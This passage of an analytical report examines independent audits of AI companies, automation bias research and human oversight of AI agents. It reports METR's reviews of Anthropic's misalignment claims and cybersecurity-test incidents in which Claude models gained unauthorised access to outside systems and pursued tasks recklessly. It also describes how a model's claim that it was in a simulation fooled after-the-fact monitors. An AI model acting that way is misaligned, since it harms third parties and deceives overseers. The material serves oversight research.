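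Another assessment, of Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, depended more heavily on the developer and looks much like AAL-1. METR (2026) worked mainly from Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, its questionnaire answers and an interview with one of its employees. METR also had ten business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which reviewed Anthropic's August claim that there was little risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models, meaning models that act against their developers' intentions. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers changed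 none of their conclusions in response to its comments.

Jurkovic and colleagues called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for giving auditors confidential access, because someone who read only the public version would have overestimated the monitoring.

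By then Anthropic had agreed to give METR employee-level access to its systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). Akinai Kanehiro (2026) reported in Japanese that six METR staff received this access, along with company hardware and a place to work. Jurkovic and colleagues had started too early to benefit, but two METR publications in November drew on much wider access.

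One of them, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was based on a private version of the August report and extensive other non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

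That right of disclosure mattered for the companion publication, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the confidential details could help its competitors develop AI faster. METR added a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an expert who saw it might have disagreed with METR.

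Anthropic redacted nothing in October, when the reviewers had seen only one document, but redacted much more in November, when METR had seen far more. Deeper access probably gave METR better grounds for its conclusions, but it also made readers rely more on METR's judgement.

### Agreeing with a conclusion without accepting the case for it

In the May, October and November reviews, METR agreed that the risk was low, but it did not conclude that Anthropic's controls were sound. A headline reporting only that agreement would be fair, but it would suggest that an auditor had approved the controls.

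Suppose an auditor examines the refund agent while it handles 50 claims a day. The agent can't get around a cap of £50 per claim, so it can lose at most £2,500 a day. The auditor certifies that possible losses are small, but privately thinks the review team is useless. A month later the agent handles 5,000 claims a day and could lose £250,000 a day. If the auditor had found that the review team caught most errors, the company would have some reason to expect the team to keep catching them, provided it could handle the extra work. The company has no such reason from the certificate it received, because the auditor based it on the low volume of claims.

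The October review is similar. Anthropic's case had eight main claims, according to the contents of its *Risk Report* (2026). These included claims that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe, pervasive misalignment was unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from several kinds of misalignment. METR agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, so its agreement lends little support to the claims about alignment and safeguards. Because models become more capable with almost every release, this reason for confidence could soon stop applying.

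In the May review, METR's own tests and the public record supported Anthropic's conclusion about Opus 4.6, but they did not fix the survey's flaws. If Anthropic relied on the same survey to show that its next model was safe, the result would deserve little weight, even though the previous conclusion was correct.

An audit report is much more useful if the auditor judges the company's conclusion separately from its evidence, and explains what would change either judgment. METR mostly did this. A finance director who sees only a certificate can't tell whether the auditor accepted the company's case or reached the same conclusion for other reasons.

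### Controls that failed, and a search that missed an incident

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations during tests built by an external partner. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. Anthropic had also switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that protect its released models, as is standard for such tests.

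Anthropic had found the three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. The scan mistakenly left out a set of transcripts. Anthropic noticed this in August while assembling transcripts for METR, scanned the missing set and found a fourth incident, from January. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

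Anthropic found the fourth incident because it was preparing to show its records to an outsider, METR, which had not yet reported anything. Anthropic might eventually have found the gap without METR, but the January incident had gone unnoticed for about seven months, and the first search had missed it. Testing the released models with their usual safeguards would not have revealed these failures, since one of the models involved was an internal research model and another was an early version of Opus 4.6. This supports auditing the organisation as well as its products.

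The wider search is reassuring, but four out of four is a small sample. Even if the known incidents were a random sample of all such incidents, finding all four again would show, with 95% confidence, only that the search detects more than about 47% of them, since 0.47^4 is roughly 0.05. The evidence is weaker than that because Anthropic already knew about those four when it designed the search. Planting mock incidents among the transcripts and counting how many the search found would give a better estimate of the detection rate.

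It also matters that Claude was reviewing records of Claude. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the incidents, its live blocking monitors reliably caught the behaviour. However, a set of monitors that read models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5, because they accepted the model's reasoning that it was in a simulation. A reviewer with the same weakness could have dismissed other incidents.

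Anthropic's explanation changed too. In July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which Claude attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed them to alignment problems as well as poor operational security. In September, Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that the internet was real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's own statements.

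Anthropic deserves credit for publicly correcting its first account, but for several weeks anyone relying on that account had a more favourable picture than the evidence supported. Anthropic then signed an agreement for METR to investigate independently for at least eight weeks. The agreement gave METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information. This access meant METR could challenge Anthropic's explanation as well as its count.

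### What laws and public commitments require

Few companies have been legally required to arrange independent audits. Illinois passed the first US state law that requires them for large frontier AI developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The governor signed the law in July 2026, and the annual audits start in 2028.

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may choose their auditors before the audit criteria are settled.

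OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November and presented the agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that is plausible, but argues that they fall short of the stronger promise OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made in September to give embedded evaluators the same level of access as employees.

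These rules and commitments apply to companies that develop frontier models. A firm that builds a refund agent on someone else's model would have to commission its own audit. Even a favourable audit of the model's developer would not show how often the agent pays the wrong customer.

### Whether auditors can be independent

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants would normally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they audited. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors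 regulators place inside banks. Gyges rejects the comparison because a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

METR's conduct is some evidence of its independence. It published severe criticism in May and October, and it did its September assessment under an unpaid agreement, so it had no fee to lose. But it could still lose its access, which an evaluator may value more than money. Six people are also very few to check a company that needed to search 481 million transcripts.

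Brundage and colleagues propose rules to reduce this dependence. Auditors would have to disclose financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. A separate body would oversee the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Standard terms of engagement would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

Shopping for auditors makes a published approval weaker evidence that a company is good. Suppose an auditor approves 90% of good companies and 20% of bad ones. If a company seemed equally likely to be good or bad, approval raises the probability that it is good to 82%. Now suppose companies can secretly hire three auditors and publish only a favourable report. If the auditors judge independently, 49% of bad companies will get at least one approval, along with nearly all good ones. A published approval then raises the probability only to 67%, even though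 the auditors are just as competent. Readers therefore need to know how many audits took place and whether the company blocked any of them.

Access to internal information can't make up for a reviewer's lack of independence. Before publishing its August report, Anthropic asked an instance of Claude Mythos 5 whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted what the company knew. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the model could read internal documents, Slack channels and the codebase, and that its review took 24 minutes. The model had broader access than Jurkovic and colleagues did, but it was Anthropic's own product, a conflict it acknowledged at the start of its review. Such a review may catch mistakes, but it gives outsiders little reason to believe that nobody has hidden anything.

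### Checklists and confidential evidence

Auditors who can't judge whether a control works may only check that it exists. Brundage and colleagues recognise that audits could become a box-ticking exercise. They want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of confirming those a company prefers, and to protect those criteria against gaming. In the refund case, auditors would plant false claims in the review team's queue as well as confirm that the team exists.

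Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature for the risk of losing control of AI. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about this risk are too vague for anyone to confirm or refute, and that no settled methods exist for measuring it. An auditor could verify every claim a company made and still miss the most important questions. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, who form their own hypotheses and look for evidence. These problems are smaller for refunds, where an auditor can test a claim such as "fewer than 1 in 200 decisions are wrong".

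Cotra also wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, so that readers can form their own views and judge the evaluators' work. Otherwise, companies could get away with choosing friendly evaluators. Brundage and colleagues would publish only a summary or redacted report and give the full version to the company's board, its executives and sometimes regulators.

METR's November assessment shows how hard it is to publish the evidence when the most informative parts are commercially sensitive. Redactions don't always matter so much. METR stated that, except where noted, no redacted information was important to the conclusions of its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot involving Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When redactions do matter, a regulator with the full report could check the auditor's reasoning on the public's behalf, but everyone else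 would have to rely on the auditor's record.

### No record of whether audits predict failures

Knowing what a favourable audit of an AI company is worth would require comparing companies that passed with companies that failed to see which later had more serious incidents. The records needed for that comparison barely exist. The study of American hospitals suggests that accreditation may reveal little about results. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public analysis of the quality of audits and auditors.

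Comparing whole companies would take too long. Suppose 10% of companies with good audits have a serious incident in a given year, compared with 20% of companies with bad ones. Researchers would need about 200 company-years of data from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. With only the six companies that agreed to hire auditors under the Accord, collecting that much data would take more than 65 years, and the companies and the audits would change greatly in that time.

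Auditors could build a record much sooner by making narrower predictions. An auditor might predict that a monitor will catch at least 95% of one kind of unauthorised action, or that a review team will stop nine out of ten false refund claims. Planted cases could test these predictions within weeks, and after a few hundred predictions an auditor would have a measurable accuracy rate. Catastrophes are too rare to measure accuracy this way, so confidence in an auditor's judgement about them would still depend on how well skill at the narrower predictions carries over.

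## The objection from calibration and automation bias

Even an auditor with an excellent record can do harm if people read more into a certificate than it states. Critics who make this objection can accept that good controls are evidence of accuracy. They worry that people who see signs of quality will rely on a system more in all cases, including when it is wrong. For example, a finance director who sees a certificate might halve the number of refunds that staff check, and the company could then miss more errors than it would have without the certificate.

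Most of the relevant experiments study people who get advice from an AI system and then make the decision themselves. These experiments show a good deal about when people follow wrong advice, but much less about how people respond to an organisation's controls.

### What appropriate reliance means

Much of this research builds on *Trust in Automation*, a 2004 review by John Lee and Katrina See. They define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help someone achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, so a clerk might distrust the refund agent and still accept its answers because the queue is long. They argue that people rely on automation appropriately when their trust matches what it can do, and that too much trust leads to misuse and too little to disuse.

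Trust can match a system's average performance and still be wrong for particular tasks. If the agent is right on about 96% of claims overall but only 70% of phone claims, a clerk who expects 96% accuracy on every claim has well-calibrated trust on average but trusts the agent far too much on phone claims. The clerk's trust lacks what Lee and See call specificity, because it attaches to the whole system instead of particular functions or occasions. They also want trust to have good resolution, which means that it changes noticeably when capability does. If a model update made the agent much worse and the clerk's confidence barely changed, resolution would be poor.

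An audit certificate could improve calibration, because people might learn from it that a system is better than they thought. It does little for specificity, since the same certificate applies to every claim the agent handles.

Overreliance leads to two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone acts on wrong output, as when a clerk refuses a genuine claim because the agent flagged it as fraudulent. In an error of omission, someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. Experiments on advice mostly measure errors of commission. Errors of omission are probably the bigger danger with an agent that works alone, because nobody looks at a claim unless something prompts them to.

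### Forty-six physicians and their citations

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured commission using two rates that separate good reliance from bad. The first, which can be called adoption, is how often people who start with a wrong answer switch to correct advice. The second, resistance, is how often people who start with the right answer keep it when the advice is wrong. Someone who always follows the advice scores 100% for adoption and 0% for resistance. A sign of quality that only makes people more deferential raises adoption and lowers resistance, while one that helps them spot wrong answers can raise both.

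The 46 physicians, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches medical texts and cites passages, and judged whether each passage supported that answer. After that, they could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%; 37 physicians improved and one got worse. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

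Adoption was 64.3% and resistance was 64.6%, so the physicians were not following CORA blindly. But both figures varied a lot with how the physicians had judged the citations.

| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's correct answer after starting out wrong | Kept own correct answer when CORA was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
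| None supported it | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

When a citation seemed to support the answers, physicians adopted 77% of the correct ones and 65% of the wrong ones, a gap of 12 percentage points. Without that apparent support, they adopted 34% and 8%, a gap of 26 points. If anything, they were worse at telling good advice from bad when it seemed to be supported.

Chanda and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that citations caused this, because every answer came with citations. The physicians also rated the support after they had seen the answer, so those who already found it convincing may have been more ready both to see support in a passage and to switch. The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from 17% to 53%. Some of the overall improvement could also come from having a second try, since no group reconsidered its answers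 without CORA.

Even if citations did cause the whole difference, it wouldn't follow that they did more harm than good. Let q be the share of disagreements in which the AI is right, leaving out cases where both are wrong. Extra deference raises the number of correct final answers if

q × (rise in adoption) > (1 − q) × (fall in resistance)

Here adoption rises by 43 points and resistance falls by 57, so the break-even value of q is about 57%. CORA was right in 121 of the 144 disagreements with apparent support, or 84%. The physicians ended up with the right answer in 70% of these disagreements, compared with the 43% expected at the adoption and resistance rates they showed without apparent support. The extra deference would have done more harm than good only if abandoning a right answer were more than about four times as harmful as leaving a wrong one uncorrected.

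The physicians' main problem was relying on CORA too little. The counts imply that CORA was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, more than the physicians were with its help, so they would have scored higher by always adopting its answer. But then they could not have caught any of its mistakes.

This narrows the objection. Relying more on a system across the board is a mistake only when the system doesn't warrant it, or when the errors it introduces are much worse than the ones it prevents. The main concern is the system's accuracy when it disagrees with a person, which can be much lower than its overall accuracy. If the refund agent is right only half the time when it disagrees with a clerk about a phone claim, a sign of quality that increases reliance as much as the citations seemed to would make the results worse.

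### Other experiments with clinicians

Older experiments found larger effects. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms, with suggestions presented as coming from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, but their accuracy still fell from 82% to 46% when the suggestion was wrong.

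Jabbour and colleagues ran a randomised experiment with 457 clinicians. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) reports that a deliberately biased AI model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and that image-based explanations gave no significant protection. These explanations showed which part of an image had influenced the model, so clinicians might in principle have noticed that it was relying on the wrong part, but most apparently didn't.

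Experts still sometimes give up correct judgements for wrong advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI system's estimate. The experts performed better overall with the AI. But in 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert whose first estimate was on the correct side of a clinically important threshold joined the AI's estimate on the wrong side. A 2012 review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties.

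That 7% can't be compared directly with Chanda's 35%, which is the share of initially correct answers that physicians gave up after wrong advice. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assisted estimates, including the many in which the AI was right or the expert had started out wrong. By Rosbach's method, the rate for Chanda's physicians would be 17 out of 736, or 2.3%. A company that reads "automation bias affected 2% of decisions" could easily miss that its staff gave up a third of their correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong.

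The pathology figure may also include some ordinary inconsistency. People estimating the same percentage two weeks apart won't always give the same number, and the experiment had no second round without AI to measure how often experts would have crossed the threshold anyway.

Participants in experiments may also try less hard than people at work. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four of the latter used experts on tasks that fitted their jobs. Several of the nine used online workers with no knowledge of the task or stake in it. The medical experiments are harder to dismiss because their participants were experts, but most of these experts worked on written cases or stored images with no patient waiting.

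Evidence from real clinics is mixed. Sebin and Karaman Sebin describe 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya where reviewers found actively harmful recommendations from a language model in 115 of 1,469 encounters. In 67 of these (58%), the harmful recommendation got past the clinician and into the final documentation. However, a later trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in how often treatment had failed after 14 days.

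Doctors clearly benefit from AI support in some fields. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women in which AI support raised cancer detection in breast screening from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women and cut the reading workload by 44%. In a colonoscopy trial, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found a type of precancerous growth from 40.4% to 54.8%. In open-ended diagnosis, however, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. These physicians, like the ones in Chanda's experiment, seem to have lost more by ignoring good advice than by following bad advice.

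Automation bias is real, but people also overrule systems that perform better than they do. An organisation that designed everything to prevent overreliance could easily make its results worse.

### Why people follow wrong advice

The usual explanations are that people have limited attention, that checking is tiresome, that early successes make them less careful, and that a fluent explanation persuades them. All are plausible, but some have more experimental support than others.

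The largest test is *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). Its 2,784 online participants checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves to control the errors. They randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong, whether anyone who rejected a figure had to supply the correct one, and whether the most accurate 10% of participants would get a small bonus.

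People who had to do the extra work of supplying the correct figure rejected fewer suggestions, so they missed more errors but also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. These effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% in this group and 66% in the other, and a regression that controlled for other factors found no difference. This supports the idea that people avoid effort, though the extra effort was in correcting errors, not in looking for them.

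People whose first three suggestions were correct were not detectably more likely to miss later errors than people whose first three were wrong. Dratsch's radiologists had all started with ten correct suggestions, so that experiment couldn't separate the effect of a good start from the effect of wrong advice. But three suggestions may be too few to show the effect of early success. A clerk who has watched an agent get 2,000 claims right might well stop checking, and an experiment with ten tables can't rule that out. Four of the last seven suggestions in the experiment were also wrong, whereas the retailer's staff might see one error in a hundred.

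The bonus made no difference either, possibly because people often lacked the knowledge to find the error. They caught 82% of misspelled figures, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for classifying emissions. Paying people to read more attentively achieves little if they don't understand the table, and it would achieve just as little with clerks who can't recognise an AI-generated photograph.

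Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Among the 1,230 participants who had completed a survey a week earlier, those with favourable views of AI missed more errors. These views were not randomly assigned, so other differences between people might explain the link. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found a similar pattern in an experiment, where people followed wrong advice most often when they reported high trust and rejected correct advice most often when they reported low trust.

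To test the effect of limited attention, Rosbach and colleagues set a time limit on half of the images. Experts relied on the AI more under time pressure. They did not give up correct judgements more often, but when they did, their estimates were further from the truth. This fits the idea that people rely on advice to save mental effort.

The evidence on explanations mostly concerns whether they help people resist wrong advice, and they often don't. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several interface designs and found that detailed explanations did not immediately change how much people relied on the system, though people found them useful. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), earlier experiments had shown that explanations can increase reliance without improving decisions, and that citations can increase trust even when they give weak support. Chanda and colleagues cite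 one experiment in which randomly chosen citations increased trust, but it measured the trust people reported, not whether they changed a decision.

### What reduces overreliance

A common remedy is to have people decide before they see the advice. *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control* (Zysk, Markus and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which people gave advice much less weight when they had already decided. But the physicians in Chanda's study all recorded their own answers first, and they still abandoned correct ones in 15 of the 23 cases where a wrong answer seemed to have support. Deciding first may reduce overreliance without preventing it, and it can also make people slower to accept correct advice.

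A broader class of remedies, known as cognitive forcing, slows people down before they accept an AI's output, for example by making them answer questions first. This reduces overreliance, but people like it less. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) examined a literature review tool that made users stop at mandatory checkpoints. Most found it easy to use, yet 22 of 63 reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. The study had no version without checkpoints, so it can't show whether or how they affected that trust. It does show that a built-in checking step doesn't ensure that people feel any need to check.

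*Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) points out a further weakness in many remedies, which assume that people can recognise when a question is beyond their competence. Someone who doesn't know the emissions rules may answer every reflective question sincerely and still accept the wrong figure. General education about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez describes a trial in which erroneous advice misled physicians trained in AI literacy.

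Information that varies from case to case looks more promising. In *Engaging with AI*, showing the system's confidence helped people follow it more when it was right and less when it was wrong. This works only if the system is less confident about the answers it gets wrong.

Making answers easier to verify could help for the same reason. If the refund agent says that a customer has already had a refund for the same item, a clerk can confirm it in seconds from a linked payment record. A passage from the returns policy might look equally reassuring but would prove nothing about the payment. Chanda and colleagues suggest that systems should show whether a source establishes an answer or only concerns the same subject, but their experiment didn't test this.

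### Whether labels and statements of oversight increase reliance

Unlike a citation, a certificate is the same for every answer, so if people respond to it, they will probably follow more of both the correct and the wrong advice. Researchers have tested such labels in several experiments, but most of these measured what people said they would do.

The most direct evidence that a statement about oversight changes behaviour comes from Zysk and colleagues. They asked 181 people to rate three job applicants, showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system, and let them revise their own. The measure was weight of advice:

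(final rating − first rating) / (advice − first rating)

The weight given to advice is 0 if someone ignores it and 1 if they adopt it completely. The average weight was 0.06 in the basic group and 0.33 among people who had read that an experienced colleague had verified the AI's recommendations, meaning that they moved about a third of the way towards the advice. No colleague had verified anything, and the recommendations came from a script, so the statement alone caused the increase.

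This fits the first half of the objection but leaves the second half open, because Zysk and colleagues didn't compare good recommendations with bad ones. A person who believes a competent colleague has checked something ought to give it more weight, and 0.33 is fairly low. The harm would come if real colleagues approved recommendations without reading them and everyone else responded as these participants did.

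Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026), in *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, came closer to measuring whether labels discourage checking. They showed 340 American patients randomly varied labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. Regulatory approval lowered the odds that patients would want a second opinion by 37%, and a statement about a clinician's oversight lowered them by 25%. If 65% of patients would otherwise want a second opinion, that share would fall to about 54% with regulatory approval or 58% with the oversight statement.

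It may be reasonable to want fewer second opinions after a clinician has verified the result, since the clinician's check is already a second opinion. Regulatory approval is not, because no regulator has looked at this patient's heartbeat. Patients responded about the same way whether the label described proactive or reactive audits, and whether the developers had validated the device on outside data or only on their own, though an expert might care more about these details. Patients seem to have noticed that someone had approved the device but not to have considered what the approval involved.

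People care about accuracy when they are told about it. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, had 3,000 American adults choose between pairs of imaginary visits in which AI would diagnose a rash. People were 32.5 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if the AI outperformed a specialist than if it was worse than a general practitioner. A clinician's presence added 18.4 points, FDA approval and certification by the Mayo Clinic, a well-known American hospital group, each added 11.1, and certification by a local hospital added 7.8.

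Every description in that experiment stated how well the AI performed, and approval still made a visit more attractive. The experiment doesn't show why. Respondents might have counted the AI's performance twice, since approval is partly a judgement about performance. They could also have taken approval as a reason to believe the performance claim, or as a sign that someone would answer for mistakes.

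Other experiments differ on whether seals have any effect. *Beyond Black Boxes* (de Almeida, Glaum and colleagues, 2026) reports three in which certification labels raised people's trust in AI systems and their intention to use them. After seeing a labelled system, people also trusted unlabelled ones less, which could penalise an accurate system whose developer hadn't paid for a label. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which seals generally made no difference, except among people who trusted the organisation that issued them.

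*Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) tested something very close to a process certificate. The researchers asked 520 people in Germany to imagine inheriting €100,000 and to decide how much an adviser should invest for them. The adviser was a person for 128 of them and an automated system for the other 392. Some of those 392 read that TÜV, a well-known German certifier, had found that the system followed appropriate processes, but that this did not ensure that it worked correctly. Others read that a mathematical proof guaranteed the system's results, and a third group read neither.

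On average, people handed over €51,673 with no assurance, €54,454 with the certificate and €56,020 with the proof. Neither these differences nor those in trust were statistically significant. But investments varied so much from person to person that the results are also compatible with the certificate adding as much as €10,000. However, people who had read about the proof felt that they understood the adviser significantly better than people with no assurance did, although the extra text explained how someone had checked the adviser, not how it chose investments.

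The warning in the certificate's description might have stopped people from reading too much into the certificate, but real seals rarely carry such a clear warning. Tausch and colleagues mention research from the 1990s on a seal for online shops, which covered business and security practices but led shoppers to expect better products. A finance director who treats a certificate for good development practice as a guarantee of accurate refunds would make the same mistake.

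Experiments that measure only trust can't show how labels affect reliance. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,610 people used a chatbot that flattered them, and some were warned about this beforehand. The more specific warnings slightly lowered people's trust in the chatbot but had little effect on how far its advice swayed them. A certificate may likewise raise people's trust in a system without changing how much they rely on it.

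Zhu et al. and Bracic et al. did vary the system's stated accuracy as well as its approval. But they report the effects of approval averaged over more and less accurate systems, so their results don't show whether approval makes people accept bad systems as readily as good ones. The participants in all these experiments were also mostly patients or members of the public, whereas the people who respond to a supplier's audit are managers who decide how much an agent may do without a person checking.

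Researchers could run a simple experiment with finance managers. They would give each manager a file of test results for a refund agent, with good results in some files and poor results in others, and add an audit certificate to half the files. They would then ask each manager whether to authorise the agent, how high to set its payment cap and how many decisions to check. If 20% of managers authorised the agent with poor results when there was no certificate and 35% did when there was one, an experiment with about 140 managers in each of those two groups would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

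## Oversight and limits on harm when the system acts alone

An agent that acts alone can turn a wrong answer into a payment or a refusal within seconds, whereas a wrong answer from an advisory system has no effect until someone acts on it. Staff can approve each action before it takes effect, check some actions afterwards, or decide in advance what the agent may do. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, similarly divide oversight into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering through limits and permissions.

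Overseeing agents and limiting the harm they cause both get harder as agents do more. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes overseers who must follow many intermediate steps, which agents produce faster than anyone can meaningfully review. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that intervening may be impossible once an agent has done something irreversible, and that the burden of oversight can cancel the benefit of letting it work alone. Refunds are a fairly easy case because each decision is short and the company can sometimes recover the money.

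### Oversight that makes a flawed system acceptable

Green (2021) examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms, and argues that people mostly can't do what these policies expect. Many of the experiments on automation bias support this view. The policies then cause harm themselves by making flawed algorithms easier to adopt, since an agency can answer any objection by saying that a person remains in charge. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame instead of the vendor or the agency's leaders.

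Suppose the retailer suspects that its agent handles phone claims badly, but the board approves the launch because reviewers will check the agent's decisions. If each reviewer handles 400 claims an hour, they have nine seconds per claim, and most of the errors will probably still reach customers. In this case the control has made things worse, because without it the company would not have launched the agent before improving it or excluding phone claims.

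Green still sees a role for oversight, but argues that agencies should first have to justify using the algorithm at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public should then be able to review and approve the justification before the agency goes ahead. A retailer could provide such evidence by testing its reviewers with planted claims before it tells the board that the reviewers make the agent safe.

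Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is probably the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Providers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system.

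The article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. A provider could supply a stop button and a training course on automation bias without knowing whether anyone would notice a wrong decision in time to press the button. The word "effectively" may give regulators grounds to demand better evidence, but how much they will demand is unclear.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation came into force on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. An ordinary refund agent probably falls outside both groups.

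### How often people approve what an agent asks to do

The best figures on approval rates come from coding agents, which ask for permission many times a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported in March that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* (Vonk, 2026) reported that the figure was 97% by August, but that users rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed.

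A 97% approval rate is consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The contrast with plans suggests that people read plans more closely, but a plan also gives them more to disagree with. Researchers would need to plant some bad requests to find out whether people catch them.

华尔街见闻's *Claude Code倒计时5天默认自动模式，多花的钱A社自己掏* describes an experiment in which Anthropic showed 1,053 paid professional testers a plainly dangerous command in place of one of the usual permission prompts partway through a coding session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check stopped 89% of the same commands, so software can sometimes do this job better than people, but someone then has to measure the software's accuracy too.

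The testers were not protecting their own files, and Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result, since its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* announced that, by default, most users would no longer approve each action. Still, the testers did much worse than people who played a browser game about the same task. Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed more than 40,000 plays of the game, in which players approved or denied an agent's commands against the clock. The average player caught about two-thirds of the threats.

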